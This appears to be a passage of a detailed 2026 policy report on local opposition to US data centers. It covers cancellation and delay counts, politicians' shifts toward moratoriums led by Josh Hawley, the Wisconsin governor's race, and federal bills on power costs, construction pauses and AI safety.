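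Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reported that the first quarter of 2026 roughly matched the whole of 2025. The value of the projects counted was 83 percent of the 2025 total, and their number was more than 50 percent higher. The group described this as a structural shift, not a temporary spike. In the second quarter the value fell by almost half, to $68 billion, although the 45 projects involved made up more than half of the large developments the group began tracking that quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

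Gil (2026), in *Nearly $200 Billion Worth of Data Center Projects Have Been Blocked*, added the two quarters to get 120 projects and nearly $200 billion for the first half of 2026. The earlier $64 billion shouldn't be added to the $156 billion, because both include the first three months of 2025.

The number of projects is probably a better guide to the spread of opposition than the dollar value. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the value fell by about 30 percent, but the number of projects rose from 20 to 45. Part of that increase may reflect more proposals and a more thorough search.

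### Separate counts of canceled projects

Heatmap, a news site that covers energy and climate, keeps its own count through its paid research service, Heatmap Pro. Its researchers survey public officials, regulatory filings and local media, and its headline totals include only projects canceled after sustained local opposition. Heatmap counted two such cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Most of the 2025 cancellations were in the region served by PJM, a grid operator whose territory includes Virginia and much of Indiana. Texas had none despite heavy development, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*.

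Fortune, whose annual numbers match Heatmap's, reported more than 20 cancellations in the first quarter of 2026, a quarterly record. By early October, developers had canceled at least $260 billion of projects that year, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). About half of that came from July through September. Heatmap considers the total an undercount because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment.

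These cancellations are stronger evidence of opponents' power than a total that includes five-month delays. But the $260 billion is a sum of announced values, and a canceled project can return. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that developers increasingly withdraw a proposal before a vote they expect to lose, then resubmit it in a friendlier place or with a different design.

The Heatmap and Data Center Watch totals cannot be added together because both may include the same project. If a lawsuit delayed a $2 billion project in March and the developer abandoned it in June, Data Center Watch could count it as delayed and Heatmap as canceled, so the combined total would include it twice, as $4 billion. For 2026, the combined total would be about $458 billion, with an unknown but probably large amount of double counting. The two firms also cover different months and may value the same project differently.

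Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, also counts only cancellations. Its figure of $64 billion for the third quarter of 2026 is easy to confuse with the one in Data Center Watch's first report. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports Relae's finding that community opposition stopped 16 projects in the quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). Johnson's article also puts the total since 2024 at $271 million, which must be a mistake, probably for $271 billion.

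Relae's $64 billion leaves out delays, so comparing it with Data Center Watch's earlier totals of $130 billion and $68 billion would misleadingly suggest that opposition had leveled off. Heatmap's total for the same three months as Relae's was about $130 billion, twice Relae's and twice Heatmap's average for the previous two quarters. Neither firm has explained the difference, but so few projects are involved that a couple of giant campuses that appear on only one list could account for much of it.

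### The totals compared with the industry's spending

In May the credit rating agency Moody's forecast that six large American technology companies, including Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Meta, would spend $785 billion on capital investments in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027. Fortune estimated that blocked projects were worth between 8 and 20 percent of one year's spending and called this "significant, but not structural". Dividing $156 billion by $785 billion gives the upper figure.

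That percentage probably overstates the effect, because it compares the full value of projects that would take years to build with a single year's spending. If developers had planned to spread the $156 billion evenly over five years, it would come to about $31 billion a year, or 4 percent of Moody's figure for 2026. The companies' spending also covers sites abroad, and some of the affected projects belonged to developers outside the six. Despite the opposition, worldwide spending on data centers rose 57 percent in 2025, to more than $700 billion, according to figures from the research firm Dell'Oro Group reported by CIO Dive.

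Moody's considered chip shortages a bigger limit on construction than local opposition. Electrical equipment is scarce too. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that one transformer part now takes three to five years to arrive, and that a new grid connection takes seven to ten years in several cities. Money has also become harder to raise. By October, 47 large data center projects had fallen through in 2026, according to *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026), which summarized a Financial Times report. People in the industry blamed high interest rates and weak bond markets as well as local resistance.

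Estimates of how much construction is late differ sharply. The energy research firm Currence expected 30 to 50 percent of the large-scale capacity due in 2026 to be delayed, mainly because of power limits and construction bottlenecks. Patrizio (2026) reports in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that about 16 gigawatts was due to open that year, but only about 5 gigawatts was under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues had rejected a nearly identical estimate from Sightline a month earlier. Using satellite images, they counted more than 5 gigawatts under construction by the two largest technology companies alone.

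Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis make the most detailed case that local opposition has done little to slow the industry so far. Over six months, their forecast of the capacity that the largest companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 percent, and their forecast for data centers that developers build and rent out changed by less than 5 percent. They argue that most canceled projects were at an early stage, with no equipment on order, and would not have opened until 2028 or later. SemiAnalysis sells data center forecasts, so it has an interest in showing that its rivals are wrong.

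If so, construction figures for 2026 can't show much of the effect of this year's cancellations. A project that a county rejected in August 2026 might have opened in 2029, and the rejection will matter only if the developer can't find another site in time. SemiAnalysis published its analysis in June, before the quarter in which Heatmap recorded half of the year's canceled investment.

The companies have less flexibility once they have signed contracts for particular sites. Fortune reported in May that the three largest had $379 billion in leases that had not yet begun, for specific buildings expected to open on specific dates. Opposition that delayed one of these buildings could cost a company a substantial amount, even if the project's announced value were small.

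## How Josh Hawley and other politicians took up the anger

Josh Hawley, the Missouri senator who told the Journal in May that people felt "under siege", had been criticizing AI since at least September 2025, when he gave a speech to the National Conservatism Conference. His office headlined the speech "AI Threatens the Working Man" in *ICYMI* (2025). Hawley's target was transhumanism, the ambition to use technology to overcome human limits, which he said rejected "the common man's worth".

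By January 2026, Hawley was urging Republicans to side with working people on electricity prices and with children on chatbots, according to Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026). He said his views had hardened after he met parents whose children had been harmed after talking to chatbots. His bills would limit minors' access to chatbots, make companies disclose AI-related layoffs, stop them from training models on copyrighted works and restrict collaboration with China. Axios also described him as a possible 2028 presidential candidate, which may have given him another reason to set himself apart.

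Hawley took up concerns about AI before most of his party did, but after they had spread among the public. In Pew's polls, the big rise in concern came two years before his conference speech. His position carried some risk among Republicans. He opposed attempts by Senator Ted Cruz of Texas to stop states from regulating AI, while the White House wanted rapid development and few rules.

In June he took the argument to an audience with close ties to the administration, at a black-tie dinner held by American Compass, a populist conservative think tank. Hours earlier, President Trump had signed an order asking AI companies to voluntarily let the government review new models. The Dispatch reported, in an article excerpted by American Compass, that Hawley avoided criticizing Trump but that his remarks amounted to an "implicit indictment" of Vice President J.D. Vance's approach to AI and relationships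 with Silicon Valley investors. "The technology will answer to our principles," Hawley told the guests, according to his office's *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala*.

### Hawley's argument from Festus

Hawley made the case at greater length that month in The Free Press, an online publication. The article, which his office reprinted as *Hawley Op-Ed* (2026), begins with the Festus council meeting. Residents asked how the data center would affect their energy bills, land values and water, and the council pointed to the developer's promises. Hawley writes that the election that removed the incumbents came "a few weeks later", but it came eight days after the council's vote.

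Hawley calls AI a tool that can do good or harm, so its effect on working people depends on the choices made about it. He wants elected governments to make those choices, rather than investors and engineers in Palo Alto, arguing that "a country governed by experts is not a republic".

Hawley accepts that automation may create new jobs, but argues that workers can't follow investment money to a new industry or region as easily as investors can. He rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because he thinks work gives people independence and a place in their community as well as wages. He also wants laws that make companies supply their own power for data centers, protect household electricity rates and safeguard local water, and he says the companies can afford it.

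Hawley argues that the gains go mainly to the companies. To show how the pursuit of profit can hurt users, he describes Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide and whose parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. Hawley says companies profit from keeping people engaged and won't change unless the law forces them to. The Senate Judiciary Committee had approved his child safety bill, the GUARD Act, 22–0 in April, but the full Senate had not voted on it. He blamed pressure from technology companies.

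The argument is strongest on electricity, because regulators can estimate what a data center adds to a utility's costs and charge the company for it. On jobs, Hawley says only that the government should find out what is happening in the labor market and "commit resources" to helping workers adapt. He also leaves local tax revenue out of his account of who gains, though it mattered a good deal to the Festus city administrator.

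Events in Festus also don't fully support Hawley's call for federal law. Residents used their vote, but the project continued because the council had already signed a contract and a majority still supported it. A federal rule on power costs might have protected residents' electricity bills, but it wouldn't have let them refuse the project. In June, Hawley wasn't asking for residents to have that right or for a pause in construction.

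### From power bills to a national moratorium

Hawley's demands on data centers grew over the year. In February he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GRID Act to keep data centers from raising other customers' power bills. In September he proposed ending special tax breaks for technology companies that build in low-income communities. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that he was also investigating OpenAI after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

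Then, just after the midterm elections, Hawley called for a national moratorium on data centers. Merino (2026), in *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*, reported the change on 11 November. The moratorium was on a list Hawley posted of things Republicans could do in the six weeks before they lost their Senate majority. The list also included defunding Planned Parenthood, suspending the gas tax, funding rural hospitals and passing the SAVE America Act. VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*, which reproduces Merino's article, quotes a spokesperson who said the moratorium should last until Congress passed a "bill of rights" guaranteeing that rates would not go up.

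Others had called for a moratorium before Hawley. In March, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, had introduced a bill to pause new data centers. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, had also called for a national pause. Newsweek described Hawley's call as a reaction to heavy Republican losses, and the timing supports that. His call was still new among Senate Republicans, and Bolt (2026), in *Republican Senator Josh Hawley Has Called for a Nationwide Data Center Moratorium*, reported it to readers of Townhall, a conservative site.

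Hawley's demand had changed less than his method. In February and June he wanted the law to protect ratepayers, and in November he wanted construction to stop until it did. A halt would give companies a strong reason to support such a law.

The condition for ending the pause could be hard to meet. Electricity rates also rise because of fuel prices, storm damage and aging power lines. If Congress guaranteed no increases at all, utilities couldn't recover those costs. If the guarantee covered only increases caused by data centers, regulators would have to decide which increases those were. Hawley's list was also unlikely to lead to a deal with Democrats, most of whom strongly oppose defunding Planned Parenthood.

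### Allies with different aims

Newsweek named five senators who might work with Hawley. It also scores every member of Congress on AI out of 5, based on public statements and legislative records, with low scores for skeptics.

| Senator | Newsweek score | Position on data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders, independent, Vermont | 1.3 | National moratorium |
| Raphael Warnock, Democrat, Georgia | 1.7 | Moratorium in Georgia, with exceptions for projects that meet his conditions |
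| Richard Blumenthal, Democrat, Connecticut | just under 2 | Stricter controls; no public call for a total moratorium |
| Josh Hawley, Republican, Missouri | 2 | National moratorium until Congress protects electricity rates |
| Roger Marshall, Republican, Kansas | 2.3 | Supports local moratoriums |
| Jon Husted, Republican, Ohio | 3.2 | Companies should pay for the power plants and infrastructure they need |

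Of the six, only Sanders and Hawley wanted to stop construction across the country. Matt Hasan, an economist, told Newsweek that a coalition demanding accountability was different from "one prepared to halt construction nationally".

Even Sanders and Hawley would end a pause for different reasons. Hawley's condition concerns electricity rates, while Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want time for Congress to regulate AI itself. A strong law on power costs alone could therefore satisfy Hawley but not Sanders.

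Warnock announced his plan in August after meeting residents near the site of a planned OpenAI data center. Georgia would lift the moratorium for individual projects that don't raise water or power bills, pollute the air or water, create excessive noise, or depend on secrecy agreements or special deals for developers. This makes the plan closer to a strict permit system than to a ban.

Outside Congress, the alliance included Steve Bannon, the populist commentator and former Trump adviser. He and Sanders both distrust the concentration of wealth in technology companies, though they disagree about much else. Rosen (2026) noted in *The unlikely coalition behind the campaign against data centers* that by July, unease about data centers had spread beyond the left to rural residents of Republican states.

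Two Republicans in conservative states acted before most of their party's leaders did. On 18 May Sid Miller, the Texas agriculture commissioner, called for a ban on new hyperscale data centers in the state, citing costs to farmers and strain on the power grid. The next day Nancy Mace, a member of Congress from South Carolina, proposed a one-year pause in her state. Neither had the authority to impose these measures. Both were responding to public opinion that had already formed, as Gallup's March survey showed, but Miller still acted more than two months before his own governor.

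Justin Pearson, a Democratic state representative in Memphis, has a better claim to have led. He had already helped organize opposition to a data center owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, and he made the issue central to his campaign for Congress. In the Journal report that JL reposted, Pearson said that people in a Republican area just across the border in Mississippi shared the worries of Democrats in his own district, and that the campaign was "building common ground". An alliance like his may hold together more easily than one in Congress, because its members object to the same project.

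National Democratic leaders were slower to respond. In *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, Winsor (2026) argued in September that the party had done little to turn anger at technology companies into a platform, "with the partial exception of data centers". On 17 November, two weeks after the election and six days after the news of Hawley's call, senior and newly elected House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

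### Republicans change position in August

The widest Republican shift came in August. In *The GOP's Data Center Panic*, a report for TIME, Elliott (2026) described candidates who had recently welcomed data centers but were now campaigning against them.

| Republican | Earlier position | Position by 25 August |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Abbott, governor of Texas | Called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" in November 2025 | Announced a pause on new data centers |
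| Mike Rogers, Senate nominee in Michigan | Supported building them | Wanted a one-year moratorium |
| Byron Donalds, nominee for governor of Florida | Mocked opponents and said "There ain't no bans coming" | Had spent more than $2 million on an ad promising to "protect" the state from them |
| Stacy Garrity, candidate for governor of Pennsylvania | Said the state should welcome more of them | Wanted a temporary moratorium |

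Ken Paxton, another Texas Republican, announced a plan on 24 August to block data centers that could use Chinese technology. He also wanted to hold data centers responsible if AI systems endangered children.

All four politicians in the table were following public opinion. Opposition to local data centers had risen sharply between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, and Donalds had reversed his position within weeks. Some may have sincerely changed their minds as more projects arrived and power bills rose. But Republican strategists treated the issue as an electoral danger. In a leaked memo, the campaign arm of Senate Republicans called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" in his Ohio race, where he trailed the Democrat Sherrod Brown.

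Some of the Republicans went further than their Democratic opponents. In Michigan, Rogers wanted a moratorium, while Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat, was asking data centers to cover their power costs, limit their water use and give communities a meaningful say. But El-Sayed had earlier said that the state shouldn't go ahead with such projects until there were federal safeguards, so Rogers was partly catching up with him. In Pennsylvania, Garrity attacked Governor Josh Shapiro for welcoming data centers, even though Shapiro had withdrawn fast-track approval for new ones.

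Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called his data center pause a "scam" and predicted that he would probably lift it after the election. Abbott lost, and Texas had lifted the pause by late November, according to *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (Hawking, 2026). The timing suggests the pause did not reflect a lasting change of view, though it doesn't prove what Abbott believed in August.

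### David Crowley and Tom Tiffany in Wisconsin

In Wisconsin's race for governor, both candidates supported data centers before moving against them under pressure. David Crowley, the Democratic head of Milwaukee County's government, said at a forum in November 2025 that the state could become a global AI and data center hub. In January, Tom Tiffany, a Republican member of Congress, praised data centers as "exciting new technology" and backed a federal bill to speed up their construction.

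Tiffany first targeted Wisconsin's tax breaks for data centers. By May he was promising to repeal them, as Baram (2026) reported in *Wisconsin GOP Candidate Is Exploiting the Data Center Backlash*. Within a week of Crowley's victory in the Democratic primary on 11 August, Tiffany was running an ad that called him "Data Center David Crowley". The attack carried little risk, since 73 percent of Wisconsinites said in a July Marquette Law School poll that the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits.

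The ad claimed that the people building data centers were funding Crowley's campaign. According to Spears (2026), in *Data Centers a Hot Issue As Governor's Race Takes Off*, this referred to contributions from construction unions. Tiffany had himself received $5,000 from a lobbyist for the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition. In October, a fact check by Kertscher (2026), *Have David Crowley and Tom Tiffany both expressed support for data centers?*, concluded that both had.

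Crowley had begun to change his position before Tiffany's ad appeared. Early in the summer he said that local communities should be able to veto any data center and that developers should pay for grid upgrades. At the time his main opponent was Francesca Hong, the only Democrat in the primary who wanted a one-year moratorium. Crowley beat her narrowly. He opposed her moratorium because it would not regulate the data centers Wisconsin already had, and in July he said the state shouldn't automatically end all its tax incentives for them.

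Tiffany's pressure better explains Crowley's next move. On 14 October, about a week after Republican legislators proposed repealing Wisconsin's sales tax exemption for data centers, Crowley said he would "absolutely" sign their bill, according to The Madison Focal's *Crowley backs ending Wisconsin's data center sales-tax exemption* (2026). This removed the clearest policy difference between the two candidates. It also didn't require him to do anything immediately, because the Legislature wasn't in session and was unlikely to act soon.

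Six days later Crowley went further and called for a pause on data center development during a statewide environmental review. The state had agreed to the review to settle a lawsuit by the Sierra Club, an environmental group, over a project in Port Washington. The review is due by January 2028, according to the Madison Focal's *Wisconsin data center review prompts Crowley to urge temporary halt to projects* (2026). A pause that began when the new governor took office in January 2027 could therefore last a year, the same length as the moratorium Crowley had opposed in the primary.

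Crowley's three main changes of position, on local vetoes, taxes and construction, all brought him closer to a rival or to public opinion in the state, though he could reasonably say that the review gave him a new reason for a pause. CBS News' *Democrat David Crowley wins Wisconsin governor's race, defeating Trump ally Tom Tiffany* (2026) reported his victory. Both he and Tiffany were former supporters of data centers who had promised to end their tax break.

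### Trump's defense of data centers

President Trump kept defending data centers while candidates in his party turned against them. In May the Journal quoted him saying they "need some PR help". In August, as more communities banned data centers, he said those refusing them were "making a mistake".

Trump did make concessions on who should pay. He issued a proclamation on power costs in March, and according to Newsweek, he said he would have signed a bill by Husted that made companies pay for the power and infrastructure their data centers need, but senators blocked it. Trump's position is compatible with much of what Hawley wanted in February, but not with the moratorium Hawley wanted in November.

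One argument for data centers is that they bring in tax revenue, and executives told the Journal that the industry should publicize this more. How much a community gains depends partly on the state's tax breaks. Wisconsin's nonpartisan Legislative Fiscal Bureau estimated that the state's sales tax exemption for data centers could cost about $1.5 billion at first and another $369 million a year. If the annual figure held for ten years, the total would be about $5.2 billion. The Wisconsin Policy Forum, a research group, said other taxes could offset some of this, including property taxes in the towns that host data centers and taxes on construction companies and their workers. So a host town may gain revenue even if the state as a whole loses it.

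The White House has relied more on competition with China. Its spokesperson Liz Huston said the administration's policy was to "sustain American AI dominance over China" for national security and the economy, according to a press report reposted as *revolt over ai* (2026). This is a weak argument against one town's refusal, because the developer can often build elsewhere in the country, but it is much stronger against a national moratorium. A long pause could push construction abroad or leave American companies short of computing power. The damage would depend on how long the pause lasted and whether it covered projects already under construction.

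Fear of China doesn't always lead politicians to support building data centers. Paxton used it as a reason to block some of them, and Hawley wants to restrict AI collaboration with China while also slowing construction at home.

The administration also used the goal of AI dominance to defend preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. After Congress failed to preempt state AI laws, Trump signed an order in December 2025 threatening to withhold funding from states that tried to regulate AI. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, led the resistance. Many Republicans have long defended states' rights, so they could oppose the White House on AI without abandoning their party's principles.

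Hasan agreed with Hawley that AI companies shouldn't pass large infrastructure costs on to ordinary electricity customers, but he called a national moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response". He would instead make developers pay the added costs of generating and transmitting their power. That would meet Hawley's condition on rates without stopping construction, but it would do little for people who object to the noise, the loss of farmland or AI itself.

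## Bills in Congress on power costs, construction and AI safety

By early December 2026, none of the main bills in Congress on data centers or AI safety had become law. The one that came closest, on power costs, passed the House 417–3 but then failed in the Senate. All of them lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

| Bill | Smallest site covered | Who would carry it out | Penalty | Progress |
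|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRID Act (S. 3852) | 20 megawatts | Energy Secretary | At least $1 million a day | Sent to the Senate energy committee |
| Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340) | 100 megawatts | State regulators | None | Passed the House, blocked in the Senate |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214 and H.R. 9442) | No minimum if the site runs AI "at scale"; otherwise just over 20 megawatts | Energy Secretary | None stated | Sent to committees in both chambers |

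### The GRID Act would take data centers off the grid

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GRID Act on 11 February, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (2026), would bar companies from building or running a data center unless all its energy, including backup power, came from sources separate from the public grid. The rule would take effect 180 days after the bill became law and would exempt data centers run by or for certain federal agencies.

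Data centers already in operation would have ten years to leave the grid. Until then, the Energy Secretary would have to certify every year that each one did not raise other customers' electricity rates. A data center that did raise rates could still qualify if its owner paid credits to offset the increase. A half-built data center would count as new and get no grace period, even if its owner had already signed a contract with a utility.

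The minimum fine is the same for every site and would total $365 million over a year. A data center that draws 300 megawatts all year at $60 per megawatt-hour spends about $158 million on electricity. For a 20-megawatt site, the fines would be about 35 times the power bill. Few companies of any size would therefore choose to pay the fines instead of following the rule.

The bill's disclosure rules have received less attention. Companies would have to publish their use of electricity, water and other utilities for the past five years and forecasts for the next five. They would also have to disclose land purchases and any deals with utilities or governments, including discounts and tax benefits. In Festus, these rules would have exposed CRG's agreements with the city, but not the council members' private meetings.

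Taking data centers off the grid creates other problems, because neighbors then live near a power plant as well as a data center. The disputes over xAI's turbines near Memphis and Oracle's campus in New Mexico were about air pollution and a gas pipeline. The bill requires private power plants to obey existing environmental laws but adds no new limits on pollution.

The ten-year deadline could also raise costs for other ratepayers. In the earlier example of a $900 million power plant, $600 million remains to be recovered after ten years. If the data center then has to leave the grid, the utility will need to find another buyer for the power or recover the money from its remaining customers. The bill sets no exit charge to prevent this.

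Hawley cited public anger in arguing for the bill. He told E&E News that voters wanted protection from higher energy costs, and that if senators didn't get the message, "voters will make sure we get it" (*Trump wants to move on data centers not so much Congress*).

### The Ratepayer Protection Act left the decision to states

Jon Husted's U.S. Senate bill, the *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), would keep data centers on the grid and try to make them pay for the infrastructure they need. Under its standard for electricity rates, a data center would pay the full cost of any new power plant, transmission line or local equipment that a utility needed to serve it, even if the developer later canceled. The data center would also have to provide a financial guarantee before the utility started work. If the developer canceled after the utility had built a $900 million plant, for example, the guarantee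 would protect other ratepayers from the cost.

But no state would have to adopt the standard. State regulators would have one year to begin considering it and two years to decide. A state would be exempt if its regulators had already held a proceeding on a similar rule or its legislature had voted on one, whatever the result. The U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026) has the same threshold, standard and deadlines.

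The bill's text is weaker than Newsweek's description, which said the bill "would have ensured" that technology companies paid for power and infrastructure. The bill also wouldn't apply to existing data centers unless they sought new power contracts, and a developer might avoid the 100-megawatt threshold by splitting a project between separate sites.

Supporters presented the bill as help with household costs. In her *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks* (2026), Kathy Castor, the Florida Democrat who led the bill in the House with Colorado Republican Gabe Evans, said that electric bills had risen by more than 18 percent on average in a year and a half. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie, Chairman Latta, and Rep. Evans on the Introduction*, the bill would write into law the principles of a pledge by seven companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, to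 cover their data centers' energy costs.

The Senate blocked the bill twice in September. Husted first asked to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can prevent. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, objected that it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. On 30 September, a vote to take up the bill got 57 of the 60 votes it needed. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) named the four Democrats in favor: Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock. The other 53 votes match the number of Republican senators, so Hawley evidently supported a bill much weaker than his own.

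Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless". His party preferred a proposal by Heinrich that would direct the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to make large customers pay for the grid upgrades they need. Husted said his bill was the only available way to lower electricity prices.

Schumer was right about the text, and Husted exaggerated, because the standard could at best prevent some future increases. But the bill would have made many states consider the question for the first time, and ratepayers lost even that limited benefit when it was blocked. Both parties also had electoral motives. Republicans wanted an achievement to show voters, and Associated Press' *Data center bill falls short in Senate* (2026) noted that Democrats knew passage could help Husted in his close race in Ohio. Husted and Evans both lost in November, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were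 the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), so the bill will need new Republican sponsors in both chambers.

### The Moratorium Act would stop building until Congress regulates AI

Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez jointly announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March. Sanders introduced it that day as S. 4214, and the U.S. Senate sent it to its commerce committee. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June, according to the U.S. House's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The House sent that version to its committees on energy and commerce and on foreign affairs.

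The Senate version would bar companies from building or upgrading AI data centers, even where work has already begun. Existing data centers could keep running. The bill doesn't define "upgrading", which could include replacing old chips with faster ones, as operators do every few years.

The bill counts a site as an AI data center if it meets either of two tests. The first is that it develops or runs AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. The second is that it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single rack of computers. Because the second test is based on equipment, it could cover a data center that does little AI work.

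To end the pause, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that did all of the following:

- required federal approval of AI products before their release;
- prevented job losses from AI and shared the industry's wealth with the public;
- kept new data centers from raising utility bills or harming the environment;
- let affected communities approve or reject a data center;
- denied data centers government subsidies and required them to create union jobs.

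One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. A later Congress could still repeal the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions. The bill's main effect would be to keep construction stopped while lawmakers disagree about AI, whereas now it continues. Ending the moratorium would normally take 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

The bill also bans exports of AI chips and computers to countries without comparable laws. Few countries would likely qualify at first, since the United States itself doesn't have such laws yet. The ban partly addresses the objection that a pause would send construction abroad, though foreign chip makers could supply some of the demand. American chip companies would also lose sales.

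Although the bill concerns data centers, Sanders argued for it mainly by citing the dangers of AI. The Office of Sen. Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* described the bill's purpose as "to ensure the safety of humanity". The bill's opening section lists ten warnings and plans from technologists and executives, including Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Only one of the ten, about Meta's planned data center in Louisiana, mentions electricity.

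Ocasio-Cortez combined the two kinds of complaint. Her statement in her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) cited government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and higher electric bills. After the midterms, Sanders wrote that most Americans wanted a moratorium and that "Democrats must deliver", Newsweek reported.

The pause would improve safety only indirectly. It would slow the growth in computing power and give the industry a reason to accept regulation, but companies could still train and release models with the computers they already have. A dangerous model built in an existing data center would not have to pass any new test until Congress passed another law.

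The House bill had nine cosponsors, all Democrats: André Carson, Steve Cohen, Jesús García, Dan Goldman, Adelita Grijalva, Jim McGovern, Terri Sewell, Rashida Tlaib and Bonnie Watson Coleman. In March, Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Frank Pallone, who is in line to lead the House energy committee in January, did not cosponsor it, though he called for national action in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

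Hawley does not appear to have turned his own call for a moratorium into a bill by early December. Without a bill text, it is unclear which data centers the moratorium would cover and whether work on half-built ones would have to stop. A law like the GRID Act might be enough to end the pause Hawley wants, but it would not meet most of the Moratorium Act's conditions.

### Hawley's bills on children, jobs and powerful models

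Hawley's office listed six AI bills when it reprinted his June article, *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026). Only the GRID Act is about data centers. The other five deal with AI companies and their products, and Hawley introduced them in 2025, before the backlash peaked.

The GUARD Act, which has advanced furthest, would create criminal penalties for companies whose products solicit children sexually or coach them toward self-harm. As introduced, it also banned AI companions for minors and required chatbot companies to check users' ages. Age checks would affect adults too, since a company can't identify children without checking everyone. Hawley has argued for the bill mostly as a way to protect children, but he also presented the Senate Judiciary Committee's unanimous vote as a sign of "where the country stands".

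Two other bills would make it easier to sue AI companies. The AI LEAD Act, written with the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, would treat AI systems as products, so people injured by them could sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings. The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would let people sue companies that trained AI on their personal data or copyrighted work without consent. Both bills leave enforcement largely to the courts, which would usually act only after people had been harmed.

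The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter on layoffs, unfilled positions and retraining due to AI. The bill would not stop any layoffs, but it could produce better figures than current job counts. Employers would decide which cuts to attribute to AI, however, and might have reasons to overstate or understate the number.

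The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is the bill most clearly focused on safety. It would set up an Energy Department testing program for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, a threshold meant to cover only the most powerful. The department would test for dangers such as a system escaping human control or helping an enemy build weapons. A developer that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day, the same minimum as in the GRID Act.

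### The frontier AI proposals of December 2026

Three newer proposals would also regulate frontier AI, the most capable models. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and give the government power to stop a dangerous model.

The AI safety bills differ in how much they require before any harm occurs. The FRONTIER Act, by the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, requires the least, as its revised version contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, by the California Democrat Adam Schiff, would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. This resembles the first condition in Sanders's bill, but the MONITOR Act would not halt construction.

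The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would station government evaluators at AI companies. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties, and regulators could limit how quickly AI capabilities grew. Most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months, a long time in a field where companies release new models every few months.

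These proposals address the risk of dangerous models rather than complaints about data centers. Public anger may still help them pass, because senators who have heard complaints about AI all year have less reason to fear voting to regulate it.

### Preemption has failed in Congress so far

The industry and the White House have wanted Congress to override state AI laws so that companies face one national set of rules instead of as many as fifty. Opponents object that Congress has not passed national rules, and that overriding state laws without them would leave people with no protection.

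In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban that July by a vote of 99 to 1. Late in the year, Republican leaders tried again to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill, but dropped the idea after members of both parties objected.

In December 2025, President Trump tried to limit state AI laws without Congress by issuing an executive order. The order threatened states' funding, created a Justice Department group to sue states over their AI laws, and directed advisers to draft a preemption bill. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration has to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. States can also challenge any loss of funding.

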